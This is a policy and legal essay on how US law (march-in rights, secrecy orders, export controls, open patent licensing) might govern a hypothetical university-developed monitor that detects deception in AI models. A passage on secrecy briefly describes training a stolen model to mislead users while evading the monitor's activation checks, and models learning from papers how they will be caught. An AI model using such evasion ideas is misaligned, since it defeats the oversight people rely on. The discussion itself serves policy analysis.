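In 1997 CellPro asked for a license to Johns Hopkins University's patents on separating stem cells from bone marrow and blood, a step in some cancer treatments. CellPro had approval to sell its device in the United States, while Baxter, which held the rights from Johns Hopkins, was not yet approved to sell its own. The patent owners had already won an infringement case against CellPro. NIH found that Johns Hopkins and Baxter were taking effective steps to bring their product to market. It also found no unmet health need, because the court had let CellPro keep supplying its device until doctors had an approved alternative. NIH was also reluctant to use march-in to rescue one company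 from a lawsuit it had lost.

In late 2003, Abbott raised the American price of its HIV drug Norvir about fivefold, and a nonprofit group responded by asking NIH to let other manufacturers make it. NIH refused in 2004, saying that patients could already get the drug and that drug prices were a matter for Congress.

Petitioners made a similar complaint about Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that came out of federally funded work at the University of California, Los Angeles. It cost $129,000 a year, according to UpCounsel's *March-In Rights and Federal Patent Power*. NIH refused in 2016 and again in 2023, both times because the drug was widely available. In 2023 it added that the march-in procedure would take so long, compared with the patent's remaining life, that it would not be an effective way to lower the price. That delay is worrying for anyone who hopes to use march-in on AI.

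A manufacturing failure caused a real shortage of Fabrazyme, a drug for a rare inherited disease, and left patients who depended on it with reduced doses. NIH still refused in 2010, because a new manufacturer would have needed years of testing and approval before it could supply anyone.

These refusals are weaker evidence than they seem that a petition over an AI monitor would fail. Norvir and Xtandi were available and the objection was to their price, whereas a developer shut out by an exclusive license may be unable to get the monitor at any price. The obstacle in the Fabrazyme case is also much smaller in AI, since a competent developer could train a small classifier in weeks and use it without a regulator's approval. And NIH's decisions don't bind the agencies that fund AI safety research. The National Science Foundation has had its own supplementary march-in procedure (*Exercise of march-in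 rights*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), though it appears never to have used it.

### Price and the 2023 draft framework

The argument over drug prices is about a definition in the Bayh-Dole Act, under which an invention reaches "practical application" only when its benefits are available to the public "on reasonable terms". Supporters of march-in say that price is obviously one of those terms. Brian O'Shaughnessy, who chairs the board of the Bayh-Dole Coalition, told Higher Ed Dive that the Act expressly rejected price controls. Senators Bayh and Dole wrote in 2002 that they had not meant march-in to be used to set prices. That is good evidence of what they intended, but they wrote it more than 20 years after Congress voted, and any reading of the Act still has to give the words "reasonable terms" some meaning.

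In 2021, at the end of the first Trump administration, NIST proposed a rule against marching in over price alone. The Biden administration dropped that provision from the final rule in 2023, and in December of that year NIST published a draft framework for march-in decisions. Under the draft, agencies would ask whether the Act applied to the invention, whether any of the four grounds fit and whether march-in would serve the Act's goals. In answering these questions, they could consider whether "the price or other terms" of a product were unreasonable.

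The reference to other terms could matter more for AI than the reference to price. A company might offer the monitor only to developers who buy its cloud computing or promise not to compete with it. Under the draft, an agency could have treated either condition as a reason to act. Opponents also saw that the framework would reach well beyond drugs. The US Chamber of Commerce argued in 2024 that it would threaten American leadership in quantum computing, according to IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents*.

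NIST never finalized the draft, so it is not binding. The Bayh-Dole Coalition asked President Trump in March 2025 to reverse it, but the administration had not rescinded it by that October, according to Zhang, and does not seem to have done so since. An agency could still consider price or other terms, because the statute has not changed, but it would have to defend that reading in court without an official policy to support it.

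### The Harvard letter

In August 2025 the Commerce Department made the most serious threat to use march-in so far. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote to Harvard that the department was reviewing all its federally funded research and starting a march-in process. He alleged that Harvard had disclosed inventions late or failed to elect title on time, neglected the preference for American industry, and not taken effective steps to put its inventions to use. He gave the university until September 5 to list every patent that came from federal grants, with disclosure dates, current uses and full licensing terms. Harvard had more than 5,800 patents in all and over 900 technology licenses, according to The Nation Thailand's *Trump administration moves to seize or license Harvard patents*.

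Lutnick's letter to Harvard departed from the march-in procedure. An agency has to consult the university informally before it starts a proceeding, and its formal notice has to give specific facts and fields of use. Patel and Yoon report in *Trump Administration To Investigate Harvard's Patents* that Lutnick identified no particular patent that broke the law. He also asked Harvard for proof that it had complied after concluding that it had not. Tarter Krinsky & Drogin's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?* calls this paradoxical.

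The letter also mixed two powers. Late disclosure can allow an agency to take title, but it is not a ground for march-in. Only the funding agencies can start march-in proceedings, and the Commerce Department did not fund most of Harvard's research. Much of the funding came from NIH. No funding agency appeared to have started proceedings when Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited* came out.

Lisa Ouellette, a patent scholar at Stanford, told Higher Ed Dive that the department had offered no legal theory. She also doubted that the threat was an effective punishment, since many universities make no money on their patents. The motive was clearly political, as the administration was already fighting Harvard over research funding, foreign students and allegations of antisemitism on campus.

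Even after the letter, the statute requires a finding about a particular invention before march-in, and bad paperwork on one patent is no ground for licensing another. Some advisers to grant recipients think the letter changed the law in practice. Cummings (2026), in *The Bayh-Dole Tripwire*, argues that a university must now be able to prove compliance across its whole portfolio on demand or face march-in. That may be sensible advice for a cautious university, but it describes the law poorly.

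Neither the department nor Harvard appears to have announced an outcome. The wider conflict continues. *3 Takeaways From the Harvard v. Trump Appeal Hearings* (Moody, 2026) reports that the two sides met in federal appeals court twice in one week of October 2026, over research funding and international enrollment rather than patents.

The episode hurts the case for march-in, even among people who want agencies to use it. Supporters describe march-in as a narrow remedy for a specific failure, but the first prominent attempt to use it was a broad threat against a political opponent. Justin Mendoza of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a group that supports march-in to lower drug prices, thought it looked like an abuse of the Act. O'Shaughnessy worries that companies will see more risk in licensing any university technology that federal money has supported. An agency that marched in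 on an AI monitor would have to persuade investors in drugs and batteries that it wouldn't do the same to technologies they had funded.

Before joining the administration, Paul Dabbar, now deputy commerce secretary, and Ted Garrish, now at the Energy Department, also suggested using march-in to stop Chinese entities from misappropriating federally funded discoveries, Zhang reports. March-in is an odd tool for this because it adds licensees. It could give an American company access to an invention that a Chinese-controlled licensee was keeping to itself, but it could not stop anyone in China from copying the invention.

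If an agency marched in, the owner might also claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying. The Supreme Court has never clearly decided whether that protection covers patents. MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause* argues that Harvard would have an easier case if the government seized title to its patents, since the university would lose their whole economic value. For compulsory licenses, a court would weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. MBHB thinks all three would favor Harvard, partly because the government had not used the power for so long and then aimed it at a single university.

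The government's best answer is that a grant works like a contract. Harvard took the money knowing that it came with march-in rights, so its patents were always subject to that condition. This argument seems right when an agency follows the procedure and proves one of the four grounds, but it is much less convincing when the agency does neither.

### Would march-in open up the deception monitor?

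Suppose the university gives the AI company an exclusive license. The company runs the monitor on its own models and refuses to license anyone else. A rival then asks the funding agency to march in on the health or safety ground.

The rival can first point out that Congress wrote "health or safety", so the ground must cover some dangers that are not medical. If the rival's model deceives a hospital or hides a fault in a control system, it endangers the rival's customers and the people around them. The company's use of the monitor on its own models does not protect them. The rival has to show only that the need exists and that the university and the company do not reasonably satisfy it, not that either did anything wrong. The agency could also limit the license to developers monitoring their own models, which would not affect the company's other markets.

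The company has good replies. The agency must find that march-in is *necessary*, and the rival may be able to use another monitor or invent one. A drug shortage harms patients whom doctors can identify, but here the agency would be predicting that some future deception will go unnoticed and hurt someone. The company could add that the rival is creating the danger itself, because nobody forces it to release a model that it can't monitor properly. It could also cite NIH's decisions and argue that the public already benefits from the invention by using the company's own models.

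The argument that the rival is to blame is weaker than it looks, because section 203 addresses the public's needs and the public did not choose the rival's safeguards. The question of necessity is harder and probably depends on evidence. The agency would have a respectable case if tests showed that the patented monitor caught dangerous deceptions in the rival's model that every available alternative missed, but with only a general concern about deceptive AI, it would probably lose. Under the government-use license, a federal laboratory could run those tests without the company's permission, provided the rival gave it access to the model.

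The practical application ground might be easier to prove if the company had bought the exclusive license and then shelved the monitor, because the agency could argue that nobody was using the invention. If the company uses it internally, the dispute would be over whether the monitor's benefits are available to the public on reasonable terms. The public use ground would need a federal regulation that sets requirements for using the monitor.

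### How long it would take

The table estimates how long march-in would take if the agency used all the time it is allowed and the company appealed as far as it could. The regulation sets no limit on fact-finding, and the times for fact-finding and the courts are guesses.

| Step | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Agency writes to the university and consults it | 30 days | 1 month |
| Agency decides whether to start a proceeding | Up to 120 days | 5 months |
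| University and company object | 30 days | 6 months |
| Official investigates disputed facts | Perhaps six months | 12 months |
| Both sides argue over the findings | 30 days | 13 months |
| Head of the agency decides | Up to 90 days | 16 months |
| Company petitions the Court of Federal Claims | Up to 60 days | 18 months |
| Court rules | Perhaps a year | 30 months |
| Federal Circuit rules on a further appeal | Perhaps 14 months | 44 months |

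That is almost four years, and the technique may be out of date in one or two. An agency in a hurry could consult the university, send the notice, hear objections and decide in about three or four months, if nobody raised a genuine dispute about the facts. But the company could appeal, and under the current regulation the rival would get no license in the meantime. If NIST changed the regulation to match the statute, a decision on the health or safety ground could take effect immediately.

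Even then, the rival would receive little more than permission to use the patented method. March-in does not cover the team's code, the labeled recordings, the exact threshold, the weights of the trained classifier or what the researchers know about making it work. The weights may not matter much, because a classifier trained on one model's activations will not normally work on a different model, so the rival would have to train its own anyway. The lack of recordings and know-how would matter more. Section 1498 lets the government itself infringe copyright in exchange for compensation, so an agency that already has the code can copy it, but the section does not oblige the company to hand over code it has kept secret.

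March-in rights also cover only the subject invention. If the AI company owns an earlier patent on reading activations, the rival could get a license to the monitor and still infringe that patent. An agency can require a university to license such background patents only if the agency's head approved a special term in the funding agreement, and here the earlier patent belongs to the company, not the university. The Act's definition of an invention also covers only what is or may be patentable or otherwise protectable under patent law. If the monitor is unpatentable, march-in rights don't apply, but the rival doesn't need a license to the method either.

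Supporters can fairly reply that the threat of march-in may be useful even if no agency ever completes one. The company has to weigh four years of legal fees and bad publicity against the profit from keeping a safety technique to itself, and it may prefer to offer its rivals a license. The regulation encourages this by letting the agency discuss alternatives during the informal consultation, before any formal notice. But the threat works only if the company believes the agency might carry it out, and it has little reason to believe that after more than 45 years without a completed march-in.

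## The case for secrecy orders

Using march-in rights spreads a technique to more developers, but an agency that worries about foreign developers may want to limit its spread. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid a patent applicant to disclose an invention, in some cases for decades. The argument for keeping a safety technique secret is that publishing it can show people how to defeat a model's safeguards, or help a rival state build AI systems that its military can rely on.

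A secrecy order always starts with a patent application. If a team posts its paper and never applies for a patent, the Act gives the government no way to stop the publication.

### How an order comes about

Suppose the university in the invented example applies for a patent on its deception monitor. According to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO)'s *Manual of Patent Examining Procedure* (2023), USPTO staff screen every application on arrival, including provisional ones, for anything that might affect national security if made public. They work from a list of technologies that defense agencies have asked to see. If the monitor is on the list, the office shows the application to the Defense Department, the Energy Department or another agency the president has designated.

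If one of these agencies concludes that disclosure would harm national security, it notifies the Commissioner for Patents, who must issue the order. A congressional committee complained in 1980 that the patent office "waits table for invention secrecy". The office can try to talk an agency out of an order by pointing out that the invention is already public, but it can do little else.

The patent office withholds publication for at least six months after filing, or three months after it refers the application for secrecy review, whichever is later. This period usually falls within the normal 18-month wait for publication, so a university may never notice the review.

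The US patent office does not send applications for inventions made abroad to defense agencies for review. A British team funded by the Alignment Project could therefore apply for a US patent without this review, though Britain screens applications under its own secrecy law.

### Is a Bayh-Dole license a property interest?

Section 181, in the U.S. Code chapter *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, makes it easier to impose a secrecy order if the government has a "property interest" in the invention. The head of the interested agency then has to believe only that disclosure *might* be detrimental to national security, whereas without that interest a defense agency has to conclude that it *would* be. The statute does not define "property interest", so it is unclear whether the government's free license to every subject invention qualifies.

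The best argument that the government's irrevocable license is a property interest comes from the Department of Defense's *DoD Patent Security Review Process* (2010), which defines a property interest as "ownership of all or some rights in the invention". The license is arguably one of those rights. The Bayh-Dole Act requires the university to state in its patent that the government has certain rights in the invention.

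However, a nonexclusive license is usually little more than a promise not to sue, and it does not give the government a patent owner's power to exclude others. The directive's one example of a property interest is a co-inventor's share, which is real ownership. In 1991 the patent office assumed a property interest only when a government agency was handling the application or the application carried security markings, according to a program description posted by the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that tracks government secrecy. A university's application would normally meet neither condition.

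The broad reading would also have odd results. The patent office does not send defense agencies applications in which one of them already has a property interest, because it expects them to review their own inventions. If a license counted as a property interest, the Defense Department would have to find and review applications from all the university research it funds. NSF would have to review the application for a monitor it had funded, even though it is not a defense agency.

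The narrow reading is probably right, though no court appears to have decided the question. The choice of reading matters less than the wording suggests, because both tests depend on the agency's own opinion, which a judge is unlikely to second-guess.

### What an order forbids

An order covers the invention in any form, not only the patent application. Under USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, the team would need permission to describe the monitor to anyone who didn't already know about it, including other university employees. If the team had already told an American colleague in the United States, it would have to inform that person of the order and the penalties. If it had told a foreign citizen, it could not tell that person about the order and would have to send their name and address to the patent office. Many graduate students in AI are foreign citizens, so a professor might have to cancel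 a talk without telling some members of the laboratory why.

There are three types of order:

- **Type I** is for unclassified technology with a military or space application. It mainly restricts exports, and it allows patent applications in 18 allied countries, including Britain, Japan and South Korea.
- **Type II** is for classified or classifiable information whose owner has a security agreement with the Defense Department. The owner must handle the invention like any other classified material.
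- **Type III** covers everything else and forbids all disclosure without the commissioner's consent, though the office often attaches a permit that relaxes this.

In peacetime an order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it any number of times if it finds that the national interest still requires secrecy. Orders in force during a war or a national emergency declared by the president last until some months after the war or emergency ends. The emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 stayed in force so long that agencies did not have to start renewing their orders each year until 1979.

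The university can petition the patent office to lift the order and, if the office refuses, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce within 60 days. The university may have to argue without knowing the agency's concerns. The office sometimes lifts an order if the applicant deletes the sensitive details and a skilled person could still carry out the invention from what remains.

Anyone who knowingly and willfully breaks an order faces up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The office can also treat the application as abandoned, and the university then loses the patent and any claim to compensation.

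Section 184 affects many more inventors than secrecy orders do, because it applies even when nobody sees a security problem. For six months after filing in the United States, a university needs a license to apply for a foreign patent on an invention made in the United States. If it files abroad without one during that period, it can lose its US patent, although the patent office may forgive an honest mistake. The rule covers patent applications and does not stop anyone from posting a paper.

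### Compensation

The owner can claim compensation under section 183 for the damage a secrecy order causes and for the government's use of the invention. This right begins only when the patent office notifies the owner that it would grant the patent if not for the order. If the agency and the owner don't settle the whole claim, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for more. An owner who has made no claim can instead sue after the patent issues.

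This rule could be a serious problem for AI researchers. If an examiner rejects the deception monitor as an abstract idea, the university can't claim compensation, but the order still binds it while it argues with the examiner. The university also couldn't expect payment for the government's use of the monitor, because the Bayh-Dole license already makes that use free. It would have to prove that secrecy itself cost it money, for example through a lost licensing deal.

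Damage from a secrecy order is hard to prove when nobody may discuss the invention. According to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, a court in *Constant v. United States* accepted that lost financing and licensing opportunities could support a claim, but the inventor got nothing after a trial because the evidence of damage was speculative. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled the next year for $63,000, according to court papers listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. The inventor in *Halpern v. United States* had found a way to hide objects from radar. A trial court told him to wait until the secrecy order ended before suing, but in 1958 an appeals court let him sue at once, with a secret trial if necessary.

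### How many orders there are

The table's figures through September 2024 are patent office data from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The 2025 row is less certain because it comes from secondary reports, including a video called *Your patent sucks*, but its totals are consistent with the official figures for 2024.

| Fiscal year | In effect at year's end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
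|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 (secondary reports) | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

New orders nearly tripled to 356 in 2024 and then fell back. The Navy asked for 168 of the 356 and the Air Force for 113, while the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked for two. Even in 2024, orders affected well under one application in a thousand. Most orders cover government-sponsored inventions, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The figures do not list universities separately.

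Nobody outside the government knows what the current screening list covers. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes the last full version to become public, from 1971, which included solar generators and inflatable boats alongside chemical weapons. The government released a 2009 version but blacked out almost everything except broad headings such as "Vehicles" and "Power Supply". Britain published a similar list from 2008 with few deletions, so Nestor doubts that the American version needed so many.

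No AI safety technique is publicly known to have been under a secrecy order. This is only weak evidence that none has been, since the people bound by an order can't talk about it. But safety researchers often publish without applying for a patent, so the government has had few opportunities to impose a secrecy order.

### Why keep a safety technique secret?

A description of a safeguard can help people get around it. Someone who stole a language model could read how its deception monitor works, then train the model to mislead users without producing the activations that the monitor detects. Some safety tests are even more sensitive. A good test of whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon needs requests that have worked on real models, so a full description of the test would also be a guide to misusing those models. Published papers often end up in training data, so a future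 model may learn from them how its developers plan to catch it misbehaving.

The other danger is that a safety technique may make a rival more powerful. A general is unlikely to let AI agents run a drone fleet if they sometimes ignore orders or hide their mistakes. Unreliability therefore limits what any military can do with AI, and a good training method or monitor could remove that limit. On this view, publishing an alignment technique funded by American taxpayers could help a rival's armed forces more than a slightly smarter model would.

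Supporters of secrecy can add that publication is permanent, whereas an agency can lift an order at any time. An order also doesn't have to keep the technique from everyone. A Type I order could allow American developers to use the monitor while restricting exports, and a permit attached to a Type III order could name the companies allowed to see it. The university would keep its filing date, and patent law would extend the patent to make up for the delay. If the agency used a year of secrecy to get the monitor into every large American model, it might improve safety more than a paper that developers could ignore.

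This argument has to be about national security, because an agency could not use the Act merely to protect American AI companies from foreign competition. In 2012 the patent office asked for comments on secrecy orders for economically important inventions, but Congress has not extended the Act to cover them.

The main objection to secrecy orders is that they can keep safety techniques from rival countries, whose unsafe AI systems can also harm Americans. The United States faced the same problem with locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In 1962 a Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt it. In the 1990s the Clinton administration reportedly refused to share the technology with China because it might reveal too much about American weapons. The two decisions are consistent, since describing the idea of a lock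 reveals much less than sharing its design.

A university could publish the general method behind an AI monitor and keep the rest as trade secrets, which requires no secrecy order. Cryptographers assume that an enemy knows everything about their system except the key. By that standard, a monitor that stops working once people have read about it is weak protection, and many of today's monitors may have this flaw. The case for secrecy is stronger for these monitors than for training methods that make a model harder to misuse, and it is strongest for tests built from successful attacks.

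### Publishing without a patent application

Even when there is a good case for secrecy, an order rarely comes in time. In the earlier example, the team posted its paper a week after the university filed a provisional application. The patent office could hardly screen the application, refer it and issue an order in a week. By the time an order arrived, developers around the world could have copies of the paper. The team would have broken no law, because the penalty applies only to people who know of an order, and the university could petition to have the order lifted as futile. Without a patent application, there would have been no order.

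The government has long understood that inventors can avoid secrecy orders by publishing their work instead of seeking a patent. Nestor quotes the director of the NSA, who said in 1979 that if one inventor under such an order had published in academic journals instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order".

Nestor thinks a 2013 change in patent law widened the gap. Inventors kept their one-year grace period, and publishing early now also protects them if someone else discloses the same idea before they file. One remedy would be to remove the grace period for inventions that end up under a secrecy order. Nestor thinks that would be fair only if the government also told inventors what kinds of inventions it is looking for. This remedy would do little about AI safety research, since a team that doesn't want a patent has no use for the grace period.

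Secrecy orders also raise a constitutional problem. An order forbids speech before it happens, and in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 the Supreme Court presumed such restraints invalid unless the government could justify them. If the government could not stop newspapers from printing its own classified history of the Vietnam War, it might struggle to defend an order on an idea from a private laboratory. Nestor concludes that the Act as a whole may well survive, because some inventions are dangerous, but that an individual inventor could have a strong case, though few have tried to bring one.

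### Classification and export controls

The government can also keep research secret by classifying work that it owns, controls or has someone produce for it. An agency that expects a safety project to yield dangerous results can classify the project from the start and fund only people with security clearances. The current executive order on classification bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security.

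For ordinary grants, the main protection is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985. It concerns "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control over such research at a university with federal funding, the agency has to use classification. It should decide before the award whether classification is likely to be necessary. It may not restrict unclassified fundamental research or its publication, except as a statute provides. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001.

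Academic work on a deception monitor would normally count as fundamental research, but NSDD-189's exception for statutes leaves the Invention Secrecy Act in place. A university could receive an unclassified grant with no limits on publication, apply for a patent and then receive a secrecy order. NSDD-189 is also only a presidential directive, so a future president could withdraw it, and a university probably couldn't enforce it in court.

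Export controls restrict the transfer of certain technology to other countries, and sometimes to foreign citizens within the United States. They generally exempt published information and the results of fundamental research, so posting a paper is usually safe. But the exemption for fundamental research applies only if the researchers have not accepted certain limits on publication. If the AI company that co-funds the monitor can veto the paper, the university could lose that exemption. It might then need a license to share unpublished details with some foreign students, though only if the technology was on a control list or the student came from a heavily restricted country.

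The Bayh-Dole Act has its own security exception. A grantee can lose its right to keep title to an invention if an agency authorized to conduct foreign intelligence decides that this is necessary to protect those activities. An intelligence agency that funded a way to detect hidden behavior in foreign AI models could use the exception to stop a university from owning the patent. The agency would still need classification or a secrecy order to stop the university from publishing.

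### The Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Act

During the Second World War, the United States applied for patents on the atomic bomb. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, wanted the government to own the inventions so that no company or scientist could later claim control of atomic energy. A French team had already applied for patents on nuclear chain reactions in 1939. Lawyers visited the American laboratories, read notebooks and pressed scientists to report anything that might be an invention. The lawyers prepared about 2,000 applications in secret.

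Some patents were eventually made public. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard applied for a patent on a nuclear reactor in December 1944, and it was issued in May 1955. Others may still be secret. The oldest secrecy orders in force date from the early 1940s, and the historian Alex Wellerstein believes they almost certainly concern nuclear technology, according to Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret*.

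Secrecy orders were only a small part of what kept the atomic bomb secret. The scientists worked for the government or its contractors, often at fenced sites, and they needed uranium and industrial plants that nobody else had. An AI safety researcher may need only a rented computer and a model that anyone can download.

After the war, Congress passed rules that went much further than secrecy orders. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing the material in them. The 1954 Act allowed patents on civilian nuclear power but kept the ban for weapons. It also requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using atomic energy to report it to the government within 180 days, unless they apply for a patent. A nuclear inventor therefore can't avoid review by not filing. The law also treats information about the design of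 nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it.

Congress could close the gap that publication leaves in the Invention Secrecy Act by writing rules for AI similar to the nuclear secrecy rules, but they would be much harder to apply. Officials can define weapon designs and bomb material fairly narrowly, but a way of reading a neural network's activations might be used to catch deception, correct mistakes or make a chatbot more polite. Even the nuclear rules have not always worked. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case that September after a newspaper published similar information.

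### George Davida and Carl Nicolai

Two secrecy orders on cryptography, which the patent office issued in April 1978 at the NSA's request, show how academics are likely to react to such orders. One went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, who had devised a new encryption system with NSF support. The other went to Carl Nicolai and three fellow inventors in the Seattle area, who had built a cheap voice scrambler, the Phasorphone, without government money and hoped to sell it to owners of citizens' band radios.

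Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly and complained to federal officials. The government lifted the order in June. Nicolai's group also went to the press, and its order ended in October. Bobby Inman, then director of the NSA, later described the Davida order as a bureaucratic mistake and the Nicolai order as an attempt to hold a line that others had already crossed.

Davida's case is the closest precedent for the deception monitor, since it involved a university, a federal grant and a technique with both civilian and military uses. An order on the monitor would probably cause a similar outcry. An agency might still win if it had strong evidence of danger. In Davida's case, however, outsiders already knew a great deal about his field, including the RSA encryption method, which was already in print.

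Inman then tried persuasion. The American Council on Education, with NSF funding, brought together academics and NSA officials, and in 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system in which researchers could send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that researchers should not accept any such restraint.

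Many researchers cooperated, and the NSA reportedly objected to only a few of some two hundred papers. But the system depended on everyone's cooperation. In 1989 Xerox withheld a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of its researchers, at the NSA's request. Someone gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties activist, who posted it online.

The government had not entirely given up on secrecy orders. In early 1987, at the Army's request, the patent office imposed one on a method of proving identity without revealing a password. Three researchers at the Weizmann Institute in Israel had invented the method and already presented it at conferences. The office withdrew the order within weeks, reportedly after the NSA intervened.

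### The 2026 pause in AI cryptography research

In late 2026 the NSA went further than it had in 1981 and asked AI companies to stop some of their research. Reuters reported on December 6, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused work on AI-powered cryptography at the agency's request (summarized in Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google largely stopped in November.

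The New York Times had reported a few days earlier that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The concern was that AI might soon break the encryption that protects the internet. Axios reported that the companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break it. Neither the agency nor the two companies had publicly confirmed the request by December 4.

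The pause is based on requests rather than secrecy orders. An order would have worked poorly because a company that finds a way to break a code has little reason to apply for a patent on it. The NSA also wanted the work itself to stop, and an order restricts only disclosure. Even with one in force, the researchers could have kept looking for weaknesses and stored the results on their own servers.

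The agency may now want firmer controls. It has shown the companies proposed rules that could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit how far customers can use AI models to look for flaws in encryption, and let the NSA see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the effort to "a secret regulatory regime".

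Officials could make similar requests about safety techniques that worried them. Few companies can train the most advanced models, so an agency could contact them all quickly, and many would hesitate to refuse a government that buys their products and may soon regulate them. Requests could also cover work that nobody has written down or tried to patent. Requests would be much less useful for controlling a method that a university team or a foreign laboratory could discover with a freely available model.

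A government request gives researchers fewer safeguards than a secrecy order. It involves no yearly renewal, formal appeal or right to compensation, and the public may never learn of it. But researchers can legally refuse. NSDD-189 would also protect a university with an unclassified federal grant, since the funding agency could not turn the request into a restriction on fundamental research without classifying the work or finding a statute that allowed it.

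## The case for patenting to keep safety methods open

A university that wants every developer to use its deception monitor may still have a good reason to patent it, because a patent owner decides whom to sue. The university can promise never to sue anyone for using the monitor, or limit that promise to people who don't use their own patents against other users. Programmers have done something similar with copyright since the 1980s, releasing software that anyone may copy and change as long as they pass on the same freedom.

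Supporters of this policy worry mainly that others will patent improvements. Suppose the university publishes the monitor without a patent, and the AI company in the example then finds a way to move the classifier to a new model without retraining it. The company can patent that method. Everyone can still use the original monitor, but in a year or two it may be of little use without the improvement. If the university has a patent on the original, the company needs the university's permission to use its own improvement, and the university can ask for something in return.

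### Pledges, licenses and pools

The simplest way for a patent owner to promise to keep a method open is to pledge publicly not to enforce the patent. Schultz and Urban (2012) explain in *Protecting Open Innovation* why users can't fully rely on such a pledge. A developer who is sued may have to prove that it knew about the pledge and reasonably relied on it. The owner can withdraw the pledge from developers who haven't relied on it, and a company that later buys the patent may not honor it. When the web services firm Commerce One went bankrupt, 39 patents on basic web protocols went up for auction, and people in Silicon Valley feared that a patent assertion entity would buy them. A written license is safer because it can be irrevocable and bind later owners.

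Many free licenses include defensive termination, which ends the license if the user sues. The drafter has to decide which lawsuits count and what the user loses. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), a message from the Linux Foundation to a committee that reviews open-source licenses, describes how these clauses changed. Some early corporate licenses, including IBM's, ended if the user brought patent claims unrelated to the licensed software. Later clauses mostly apply only to claims that the licensed work itself infringes a patent. A user who brings such a claim loses only the patent license under Apache 2.0, but also loses the right to copy the software under some other licenses.

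The Linux Foundation's license for AI models, OpenMDW 1.1, also ends if a user sues over copyright in the model. Richard Fontana of Red Hat objected to this in a message quoted in *For Approval* (Chestek, 2026). A programmer who sues because they think a developer trained a model unlawfully on their code could lose the right to use related software. In the same discussion, Duan (2026) argued that a termination clause deters people only if they can know in advance what they would give up. Still, developers seem willing to use such terms. By August 2026, 12 publishers had released 48 models or groups of models under OpenMDW, according to *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026).

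Defensive termination doesn't deter a patent assertion entity, because such an entity doesn't build models, so it doesn't need a deception monitor and has no license that could be terminated.

A share-alike term requires users to license their improvements on the same terms as the original. In copyright this is called copyleft, and it depends on the concept of a derivative work. Patent law has no equivalent, so Schultz and Urban's model license, the Defensive Patent License, covers every patent its users own or later obtain. Each user licenses all of them free to every other user and promises not to start a patent suit against any of them. A user can leave on six months' notice, but the licenses it has already given continue, while the others may cancel the licenses they gave it. This could work for a small software company, but a university would have to include its drug patents, many of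 which it has already licensed exclusively. The license is also poorly suited to spreading a safety technique because it leaves users free to sue anyone outside the group.

In a patent pool, several owners license their patents to one another or to anyone on common terms. The Open Invention Network, which protects the Linux operating system, offers its patents free to anyone who agrees not to assert patents against Linux. If someone does assert patents against Linux, the network can assert its own in response. Schultz and Urban point out that users have to trust the organization, since nothing legally guarantees that it will never sell its patents to someone hostile.

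### A license for the deception monitor

A license for the monitor could say the following:

1. Anyone may use the monitor on any model, free of charge, until the patent expires.
2. The university may not withdraw this permission, except as item 5 allows.
3. Anyone who later acquires the patent must keep these promises.
4. A user who patents an improvement must license it free to all other users. An improvement is any method that still uses the patented monitor.
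5. A user who sues someone for using the monitor or an improvement loses the free license, unless the other side sued first.
6. A user who loses the free license may keep running the monitor on models it has already released, but must pay a royalty stated in the license.
7. Any user may go to court to enforce the duty to share improvements.

Patent law has no concept of a derivative work, so item 4 covers only methods that would infringe the university's patent without a license. It does not affect the company's other patents, so the company has less reason to refuse the license. US antitrust agencies judge such terms by their effects, and they are less concerned when the licensee can also license the improvement to others.

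Item 6 is unusual because it penalizes a developer with a royalty instead of ending its license, so the developer's models don't become less safe. Under ordinary defensive termination, the developer would have to switch off the monitor or risk a lawsuit, and switching it off would put the people who use its models at greater risk.

The Bayh-Dole Act allows all of this, but the university must turn down the company's request for exclusivity and pay its own patent costs. The license doesn't include the labeled recordings or the exact threshold, so the university must also publish those if it wants rivals to get the monitor working quickly.

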